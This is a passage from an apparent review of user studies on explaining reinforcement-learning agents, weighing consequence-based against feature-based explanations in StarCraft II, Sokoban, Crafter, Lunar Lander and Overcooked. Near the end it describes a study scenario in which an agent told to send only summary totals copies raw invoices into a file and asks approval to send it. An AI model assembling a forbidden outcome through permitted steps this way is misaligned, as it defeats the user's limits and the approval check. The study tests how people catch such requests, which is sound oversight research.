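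A user can also ask why the agent did not build barracks. Barracks also lead to soldiers and then to destroyed enemies, so the goal alone can't explain the choice. The program estimates the circumstances in which the agent would have chosen barracks. In the published example, the agent has one depot and would need three. The user reads that the agent built a depot to have more depots, because its goal is to destroy more units and buildings. This explanation omits the two numbers, which would have let the user predict barracks after two more depots.

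An engineer has to draw the graph by hand. The program learns only the size of each effect, by fitting equations to the agent's stored experience. Saulières considers the hand-drawn graph the method's shortcoming and describes later work that learns a graph from the agent's interactions with its environment.

A more serious problem is that the equations describe the game rather than the agent. A follow-up by the same group, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), acknowledges that the equations show why an action would be good but not why the agent chose it.

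Madumal and colleagues checked the equations by using them to predict the agent's actions, assuming it takes whichever action has the largest effect. The best predictions were right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II, but only about 57% of the time for a simulated two-legged walker. The user study used StarCraft II, so it tested the method on the task where these predictions were most accurate.

### Predicting moves in StarCraft II

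The study had 120 participants, recruited online and split into four groups of 30. They watched five clips of the agent playing, and three of the groups could ask why it had or had not taken an action. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action each time. A correct prediction earned 2 points and "I don't know" earned 1.

| What people saw | Average score out of 16 |
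|---|---|
| Video only | 8.53 |
| Video and relevant variables | 8.97 |
| Video and detailed causal graph | 10.20 |
| Video and causal graph | 10.90 |

The relevant-variable explanations named a variable that the action was likely to increase. The detailed graph also showed the smaller actions that make up each of the agent's four actions.

Only the simpler causal graph did significantly better than the video alone (p = 0.006) and the relevant variables (p = 0.034). Counting "I don't know" answers as wrong lowers no group's average by more than 0.1, so participants seldom gave them. The scores therefore correspond to about 5.5 correct predictions out of 8 with the simpler graph and 4.2 with the video alone. The simpler graph's advantage over the relevant variables is uncertain, with a published range from 0.1 to 3.8 points.

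The relevant-variable explanation, such as "this action is likely to increase the number of depots", describes an effect of the action rather than a part of the input that influenced the agent. The study therefore compared the first link of a chain of consequences with a chain that reaches the goal. Both groups read causal sentences and saw a graph, so the difference between them probably comes from the links to the goal rather than from plain language or causal wording. Those links also add information, but the detailed graph contained even more and did not raise the score further.

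Four of the eight questions involved a chain that participants had already seen, and the other four required them to combine chains. Participants did slightly worse on the questions that combined chains, which are the better test of understanding. Madumal and colleagues report no separate significance test for these questions.

People rated the simpler causal explanations significantly higher than the relevant variables for completeness, sufficient detail and satisfaction. Ratings of how well they understood the agent did not differ significantly between groups, even though their predictions did. Trust did not differ significantly either, and Madumal and colleagues suggest that their agent may not have been a trustworthy player.

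In the follow-up, the researchers first asked 30 people to explain the agent's behaviour. Their 240 explanations often mentioned a later action that the present one made possible, such as building barracks so that the agent can train soldiers. The researchers therefore added a network that predicts this later action, and a decision tree trained to copy the agent's choices. The tree supplies features and the graph supplies the goal, so an explanation might be that the agent has four soldiers and aims to destroy more enemies. In a study of 90 people, the new explanations led to better outcomes than two baselines across three scenarios. Because they combine features, consequences and a future action, the study doesn't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

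### The influence of each source of reward

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a method that needs no hand-drawn graph. They first released it in 2022 and later revised it. While the agent trains, they also train a separate network for each source of reward, such as the goal or a dangerous object. These networks, called influence predictors, learn from the agent's experience with the target

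U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

where r_c is the reward from source c. Taking the absolute value turns penalties into positive numbers, so U_c measures the strength of a source's influence, whether good or bad. The predictors don't change the agent's policy.

The method resembles reward decomposition, but each predictor assumes that the agent will later take the best actions for reaching that predictor's own source, which for a penalty means heading towards the danger. On the square before the fork, the guard's predictor gives moving forward a value of 10 × 0.2 × 0.9² = 1.62. The agent will turn right, so its actual expected penalty is zero. The influence is therefore more a measure of how near the danger is than a forecast of harm.

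To answer "why right rather than left?", the program simulates both paths, as COViz does. In the simpler version of the method, it averages each influence along each path, drops those that are similar on both, and puts the rest into a sentence template. If the guard misses in the simulated run, the guard's average influence is about 1.3 on the left path and 0.3 on the right. The user would read that the left path passes through a region influenced by the guard and that going right "feels safer".

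The goal's average influence is about 7.9 on both paths, so the program would omit it. The average doesn't depend on path length, so the user would not learn that the agent has accepted a longer walk. The sentence also leaves out the one-in-five odds.

Alabdulkarim and colleagues added each action's positive influences and subtracted its negative ones to test whether the totals could reproduce the agent's choices. In their first test environment, the action with the highest total matched the agent's choice 72% of the time. Agreement rose above 90% where the influences were strongest, so the method seems more reliable close to rewards and dangers.

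### Learning which shape is dangerous

In the first study, 81 people watched a red triangle travel to a green square past coloured shapes, some of which carried a penalty. They predicted whether the triangle would go up or down. The first prediction was always wrong, because the program chose which shape carried a penalty after each person had answered. It then kept the penalty on that shape for two more predictions. After each answer, people saw the correct path, and all but one group also saw an explanation.

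| Explanation | People with both later predictions right |
|---|---|
| Text from the influence predictors | 86% |
| Average Q-values of the two paths | 67% |
| Heat map of state values | 63% |
| None | 55% |

Only the difference between the text and no explanation was statistically significant. Each group had about 20 people, and the gap between the text and the Q-values was four people.

The heat map in this study coloured each square by the highest return the agent expected from there, not by the square's influence on the agent's choice, as a saliency map would. At the fork, a value map like this would give the first square on the left 5.2 and the first on the right 6.56. It would show which way is better, but not that the guard is the reason. The study therefore doesn't directly compare consequence-based with feature-based explanations.

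The text had a more specific advantage because it named the only thing people needed to learn, which was the shape the agent avoided, as in "the dangerous blue obstacles". The other groups had to work this out from colours, numbers or the agent's path. A feature-based sentence such as "the agent went up because of the blue squares" might have worked just as well, but no group saw one.

People also found the text easier to understand, rating it 4.38 out of 5, compared with 3.28 for the Q-values and 3.00 for the heat map. Putting numbers into a sentence evidently does not make them easy to use, since the Q-value explanation was also a sentence, one that gave two averages (9.84 and 9.66 in the published example).

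### Predictions in a disguised game

The second study used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of the building game Minecraft. The agent had to collect materials and make tools to reach a diamond, and 15 influence predictors tracked its rewards. Alabdulkarim and colleagues replaced the game's pictures, showing trees as rocks and zombies as ducks, so that people could not rely on what they knew about Minecraft.

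The 96 participants predicted one of the agent's choices, saw an explanation if their group received one, and then predicted a later choice. One group read the new text, which listed the strongest influences on the agent after its choice and after the alternative. One such explanation was that the agent would prioritise building a table and a stone pickaxe after getting wood from a sparse forest, but would have had to contend with zombies if it had chosen a dense forest. Another group saw the agent's value for each option, and a third saw no explanation.

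Of the people who saw the text, 72% answered the later question correctly, compared with 28% of those who saw values and 34% of those who saw neither. On the earlier question, asked before the explanation, the figures were 41%, 28% and 38%. The two questions were different, so the comparison between groups is more reliable than the rise within one group.

The size of the advantage partly reflects how closely the text matched the test. The text listed what the agent would prioritise next, and the correct answer was the option linked to the strongest influence at the later decision. People could probably answer by looking for an option that matched the list. Of the 96 reasons this group gave, 41 relied on the explanation alone. Alabdulkarim and colleagues argue that the text did not give the answers away, because other participants added their own reasoning, but people may add reasons to an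 answer they have already read.

Participants also ranked the influences on the agent at the first decision. Those given the text made much smaller errors (1.19 on average, compared with 3.09 for those given the values and 3.63 for those given no explanation). But the text listed the main influences on that decision, so the task tested whether people had taken in the explanation more than whether they could apply it to a new case.

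Satisfaction ratings differed significantly only on the amount of detail. Alabdulkarim and colleagues state that people found the text more detailed than the values, but the published averages are 3.33 for the text and 4.06 for the values. Either the statement or the averages must be wrong, unless a lower number meant a better rating.

### Does the text have to mention consequences?

Alabdulkarim and colleagues acknowledge that they compared their text only with visual and numerical explanations, not with other kinds of language. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, come closer to separating the effect of language from the effect of content. They train a decision tree to copy an agent's choices, trace the path through the tree for one decision, and have a language model turn that path into text.

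The path lists the features that the tree checked, such as whether a room is unexplored or contains rubble. The explanations are thus based on features, although the language model may infer a goal from them. People predicted the agent's actions more accurately with these explanations and found them as helpful for predicting as a human expert's explanations. This suggests that an explanation can improve predictions without a forecast of consequences.

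Zhang and colleagues also had the language model write explanations without the tree's path. In one set of 20 cases from a simulated rescue mission, the agent was pursuing a long-term goal and prioritised exploring. A human expert judged the model's account of this strategy correct in 18 cases when the model had the tree's path, 8 when it had examples of the agent's past states and actions, and 4 when it had no information about the agent's behaviour. All three sets of explanations were in ordinary prose, so the language alone can't explain the difference. Participants struggled to notice details that the model had invented, so fluent text could make a false explanation harder to detect.

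For the two earlier methods, the most plausible reason for the better predictions is that the text gave participants a relevant fact the other groups lacked: how an action leads to the goal in StarCraft II, which shape was dangerous, or what the Crafter agent would prioritise. Some of these facts concern consequences, but a dangerous shape is also a feature of the input. A fairer comparison at the fork would tell one group "it went right because there is a guard on the left" and another "it went right because it might be caught on the left". These sentences have the same form and nearly the same length, but only the second describes an event.

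### Right predictions without the reason

Some Crafter participants could use the list of priorities without knowing what the priorities were for. One answered every question correctly but still wrote of the agent that "her motivation doesn't make sense to me". Another felt that the descriptions covered what the agent was doing but not necessarily why. Some people made up their own reasons for the agent's behavior, including one who suspected that the ducks were evil robots.

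Knowing an agent's next action doesn't reveal the reason for it either, because several reasons can fit the same action. In a study by Towers and colleagues, people who were told an agent's next action identified its goal little more often than they would have by guessing. Zhang and colleagues tested a language model instead of people, and scored its predicted actions and its reasons separately. When the model had no information about the agent's behaviour, it predicted the next action correctly in 13 of 20 cases but gave a correct reason in only 5. In another set of cases, where it had the tree's path, it gave a correct reason 15 times but predicted the right action only 8 times, which is possible because one reason can fit several actions.

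In their rescue simulation, for example, an engineer robot moves east. This move fits both a policy of exploring every room first and a policy of clearing rubble as soon as the robot finds any, so a person who predicts it could have either policy in mind. The two policies differ at the next step, so asking about that step would show whether the person knew which one the robot was following.

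## Do explanations help people diagnose failures or do the task?

In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) had people play a puzzle game themselves instead of predicting what an agent would do. Players who read why an action failed (which required condition was missing) finished much faster than players who saw saliency maps. However, the text gave players a rule of the game, while the maps only showed them where to look.

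### The condition that was missing

In Sreedharan and colleagues' method, the user proposes a different plan, called a foil, and a program tries it in the agent's model of the task. If the plan fails, the program identifies an unmet precondition, which is something that must be true for an action to work. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a user might ask why the agent jumps over a skull instead of walking left. The explanation is that walking left works only if there is no skull on the left.

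The program needs a list of concepts that people use for the game, and a classifier that detects each one, to find the condition. It lists every concept that was absent when the action failed, then samples nearby states and crosses off any concept that is absent from a state where the action works. If nothing is left, the program reports that its vocabulary is incomplete. A concept that is present almost everywhere can stay on the list by chance, so the program also estimates how likely each remaining candidate is to be a real precondition. In one Montezuma's Revenge example, it gave the right answer a probability of only 0.51, although it had eliminated every alternative.

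If the user's plan would work but cost more, the program gives a minimum cost instead, such as "attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500".

An explanation that names a missing condition is only partly consequence-based. "The push failed because the switch was off" mentions a consequence, the failure, but the new information is a feature of the state. The cost explanation is closer to being consequence-based because it describes what the action would lead to. Both explanations describe how the task works, and the method assumes that the agent chose sensibly given the task's rules.

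Neither version would explain the fork. The agent can always go left, so there is no missing condition to report. The guard misses four times out of five, so the minimum penalty for going left is zero. Sreedharan and colleagues developed the method for tasks without chance and say it would be easy to extend, but the extended version would need to report something other than a minimum.

### Finishing the puzzle

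Sreedharan and colleagues ran their test on a version of Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes a box to a target. In this version, the player had to turn on a switch before pushing the box. The researchers asked participants to finish within three minutes and offered a bonus for the fastest times. If someone pushed the box too early, the attempt ended, an explanation appeared, and the player started again.

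One group read the missing condition. The other saw a saliency map and was told that it showed what an AI agent would focus on. The maps were made with a variant of the method by Greydanus and colleagues, and every map highlighted the area containing the switch.

| Explanation | People | Average time | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | 23 | 43.8 seconds | 35.9 |
| Saliency map | 25 | 134.2 seconds | 52.6 |

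Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.021 for time and 0.038 for steps). The map group took about twice as long per step, perhaps because its members were working out what the highlighting meant. The averages are imprecise, though. The published time for the map group is 134 ± 62 seconds, and judging by the p-values, the ± 62 is probably a margin of error. If so, individual times varied widely, and a few very slow players could account for much of the gap.

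The map could show players where the switch was, but not that they had to turn it on. The text stated that rule. The result is therefore good evidence that stating a rule in words helps, but weak evidence that explaining consequences works better than explaining features, because the map group was not given the rule in words. The study also had no group without an explanation, so it is unclear whether the maps helped at all. The researchers excluded another 12 people who did not report looking at the explanation.

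In a separate test with 40 other students, 19 of 20 preferred an explanation that gave the missing condition to a shorter one that gave the failed action. For costs, 16 of 20 preferred the general rule to a list of each step's cost. People evidently did not want the shortest answer, but this test measured only their preferences.

### The world the agent expected

Failures can be harder to diagnose when the agent depends on something that its task doesn't require. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) try to reveal such dependencies by generating a picture of a world in which the agent would have acted as the user expected.

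The agent learns a transition model, or world model. The researchers also train a second network, the reverse world model, on the same experience in reverse order. Given a state and the action that led to it, this network predicts the previous state. When a user names the action they expected, the world model predicts the state it would lead to. The reverse world model then predicts a state that would normally come before that one, and the user sees this earlier state as a picture.

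The method predicts a consequence while producing the explanation, but the user sees only an altered version of the present, as in GANterfactual-RL, so the explanation is feature-based with a foil. If someone asked why the agent at the fork did not go left, the ideal picture would show the fork without the guard.

The method may not produce that picture. From the real fork, the forward model would predict a left-hand path with a guard beside it, and the most natural state before that is the fork with the guard still there. An agent trained on forks with and without guards could easily produce a picture identical to the present state. This problem was less likely in the user study because each agent had trained in a single world that never changed, so its reverse model had learned only the original layout.

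### What went wrong with the coffee?

Singh and colleagues trained four agents to make coffee in a modified version of Crafter. The recipes used odd ingredients such as lava, so that people could not rely on common sense. After training, the researchers moved, blocked or removed one object in each world. They had made the agents brittle so that these changes would disrupt them.

All 70 participants watched a video of each agent and saw four snapshots from the video. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with a generated picture of what the agent had expected. The other 33, the control group, did not see these pictures. Participants identified the cause of the failure by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

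| What the researchers changed | Correct with generated pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe did not need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved a necessary object | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked a necessary object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed a necessary object | 84% | 42% |
| All four scenarios | 65% | 27% |

The pictures made a large difference, which was significant in every scenario. But they made the diagnosis almost a spot-the-difference puzzle. An ordinary screenshot of the world before the change, which the control group did not get, might have worked just as well. The reverse model would be more valuable if nobody had such a record or knew which earlier moment to compare.

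The first scenario is the most interesting for a developer because the agent had come to depend on an object that was irrelevant to the recipe, like the agent that follows a painted arrow at the fork. Only 10 of the 37 people given pictures found the cause, compared with one person in the control group. Some of the other 27 may have noticed that the object was missing but dismissed it as unimportant.

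People who saw pictures were significantly more satisfied and reported lower cognitive load, whereas reward bars had increased mental demand in the tank experiment. The picture group averaged 3.55 minutes per scenario, about the same as the control group's 3.68.

They also reported more trust (p = 0.034), but this may not be a good result, since they had just watched the agents fail or struggle four times. One questionnaire item was about whether they were wary of "the tool", so some may have been rating the explanations and others the agent.

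Singh and colleagues hope that users will act on such explanations by changing the environment, for example by putting a missing object back. Participants only had to identify the cause, so the study doesn't show whether they could have fixed the problem.

### Learning from an expert before playing

In the Sokoban and coffee studies, the explanation was about the same problem people were trying to solve. In *State2Explanation*, Das, Chernova and Kim (2023) tested whether people could learn from explanations of an expert agent's play and then do better in their own games.

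Das and colleagues' explanations use a concept to link each action to the goal of the game. They require a concept to relate to the goal and apply in many situations, so in chess "king safety" qualifies but "knight in A4" does not. In Connect 4, where players drop tokens into a grid and try to get four in a row, a move may block the opponent's win. In Lunar Lander, firing an engine may reduce the spacecraft's tilt. Most of these explanations are consequence-based because they describe what an action achieves.

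To choose an explanation, a network converts the state and action into one list of numbers and each possible explanation into another. Training moves matching lists closer together and pushes mismatched ones towards a distance of 1. The program then picks the explanation whose list is closest to the one for the current state and action. Its first choice was right about 88% of the time in Connect 4 and nearly always in Lunar Lander. Das and colleagues also used the network to give the agent extra rewards during training, which helped it learn Connect 4 faster.

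The network learned from examples that the researchers labelled using rules about the game. Its explanations therefore describe why an action is useful, but the agent may have chosen it for another reason. This possible mismatch matters more for finding a fault in the agent than for teaching someone to play.

Participants played two practice games and three scored games, interacted with the expert agent with or without explanations, and then played three more scored games. The researchers measured how much each person's average reward per action changed.

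The Connect 4 experiment had 75 participants in five groups. People who received the program's concept-based explanations improved significantly more than those who received no information, those told only the expert's action, and those told both the action and how its value compared with other actions. They improved about as much as people whose explanations always used the correct concepts, so the program's mistakes did little harm.

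The same approach failed at first in Lunar Lander, where 105 people were split into seven groups. The agent acts many times a second, and almost every action reduces the lander's speed, so the explanations were repetitive. Das and colleagues tried two changes, removing concepts that were not important at that moment and grouping repeated actions, as in "For the next 4 steps, alternate firing left and right engine to decrease tilt".

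Only the version with both changes led to significantly more improvement than no explanation. It also outperformed the original explanations, which contained more information. An explanation can therefore be correct and relevant to the goal but still too long or too frequent to teach people much.

The scoring probably favoured these explanations, because Das and colleagues took the Lunar Lander concepts from the game's reward function and scored people with the same function. Someone who read about reducing tilt, for example, earned points for doing so. Reducing tilt is part of landing well, but the number of safe landings would be a more independent test. Each group also had only about 15 people. The study shows that named effects can teach people more than numerical values can, but not whether they teach more than highlighted features, because nobody saw a saliency map.

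### Explanations during fast play

People in that study could apply what they had learned after the explanations ended. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) gave people explanations while they played Overcooked, a game in which a person and an agent cook and serve soup together in a cramped kitchen.

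The agent has a manager that chooses one of 12 subtasks, such as putting an onion in a pot, and a worker that carries it out. A program turned the manager's choice into a short message when the message was likely to help, for instance when the person was standing in the agent's way. Messages came at least six seconds apart. Fourteen people saw them as text at the bottom of the screen, 10 heard them as speech, and 14 received none. Everyone played four 80-second rounds.

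People given explanations scored 114 points on average, compared with 125 for people without them. The difference was not significant (p = 0.136), and the study was too small to detect a moderate effect reliably. The 95% interval for the effect of explanations, calculated from the published statistics, runs from a loss of about 25 points to a gain of about 4. The study therefore doesn't show that explanations made people play worse, but it makes a large benefit unlikely for players like these.

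Scores rose by 4.6 points per round without explanations, 8.0 with text and 11.2 with speech. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt to the agent, although the difference between players with and without explanations was again not significant (p = 0.087). The faster improvement may only reflect a worse start, because in straight lines fitted to the published averages, people with explanations are about 18 points behind in the first round and still 4 behind in the last. Their conference abstract gives a slightly different rate for the control group and a higher p-value (0.158).

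Some people did not notice the text until late in the session because they were watching the middle of the screen. The messages could also become outdated quickly. The game ran at 10 steps a second and the manager chose again at every step, so it made 40 choices while one message was on the screen. A message could therefore report the manager's choice accurately and still mislead the player about what would happen next. One participant complained that the agent would announce one thing and then do another.

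Spoken explanations were harder to miss than text, but people who heard them rated their bond with the agent at 3.2 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for text and 4.7 for no explanation (p = 0.003). Fernandes and Sardinha think a speaking agent sounds like a partner making commitments, so people mind more when it changes its plan. The lower rating for speech needs confirming, because the conference abstract reports no significant differences on the same questionnaires.

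The participants were also experienced players, rating their familiarity with video games at 8.1 out of 10 on average. Fernandes and Sardinha describe an earlier Minecraft study by Paleja and colleagues in which short messages about what the agent was doing helped novices, while explanations made experts perform worse. Experienced players may already work out what a teammate is doing from its movements, so a message gives them more to read but little new information.

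Results were better with a different display in the same game. In *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a separate network on an agent's past games to predict its next several actions. They drew the predictions as arrows and icons in the kitchen, and report that teams performed better and that people were significantly more aware of what was happening. The arrows appeared where players were already looking. The network also predicted the agent's actual actions, so it could learn to predict changes of plan. But the two studies used different agents and kitchens, so the display may not explain their different results.

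None of these studies compared giving people the same explanation before play and during play. They therefore don't show whether people learn more when they have time to study an explanation, though they plausibly do. Lunar Lander would suit such a test, because one group could study the shortened explanations before flying and another could receive them in flight.

### Approving a language-model agent's actions

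Agents that use a language model to choose actions, such as sending emails or editing files, often ask a person for approval before acting. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which includes a survey of 115 software practitioners, found that people use rules of thumb, such as familiarity and risk, to decide what to permit, without fully assessing what the agent is about to do. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), almost all students were dissatisfied when an agent sent an email without showing it to them first.

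No 2026 study appears to have compared previews of consequences with highlighted inputs for these agents. The closest is *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). In its main example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks harmless unless the user knows where the file's contents came from.

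Eighty people, divided into four groups, each approved or denied 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The first group saw only a short description of each request and approved 55% of the unsafe ones. The second group also saw the exact details of the action and approved 43%. The third group saw all of this along with the user's original instructions and a chronological log, and approved 32.5%. The fourth group had the same facts as the third, but with a sentence stating what the action would do, and approved 24.2%.

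Most of the improvement therefore came from giving people more information. After statistical adjustment, stating the consequence reduced unsafe approvals by another 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The screen also highlighted the log entries behind the statement, so any benefit could have come from the highlighting. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, each group approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests. Every consequence statement in the study was meant to be correct, and Hossain and colleagues recommend testing whether people would notice a false one.

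In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) show people the decisions that an agent makes without being asked, such as which formula it uses to work out how many dishes a party needs. The 16 people in their study felt more involved when they had this display, and six discovered unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. Participants also found the task more mentally demanding with the display, giving it a median rating of 5 out of 7, compared with 2.5 without it.
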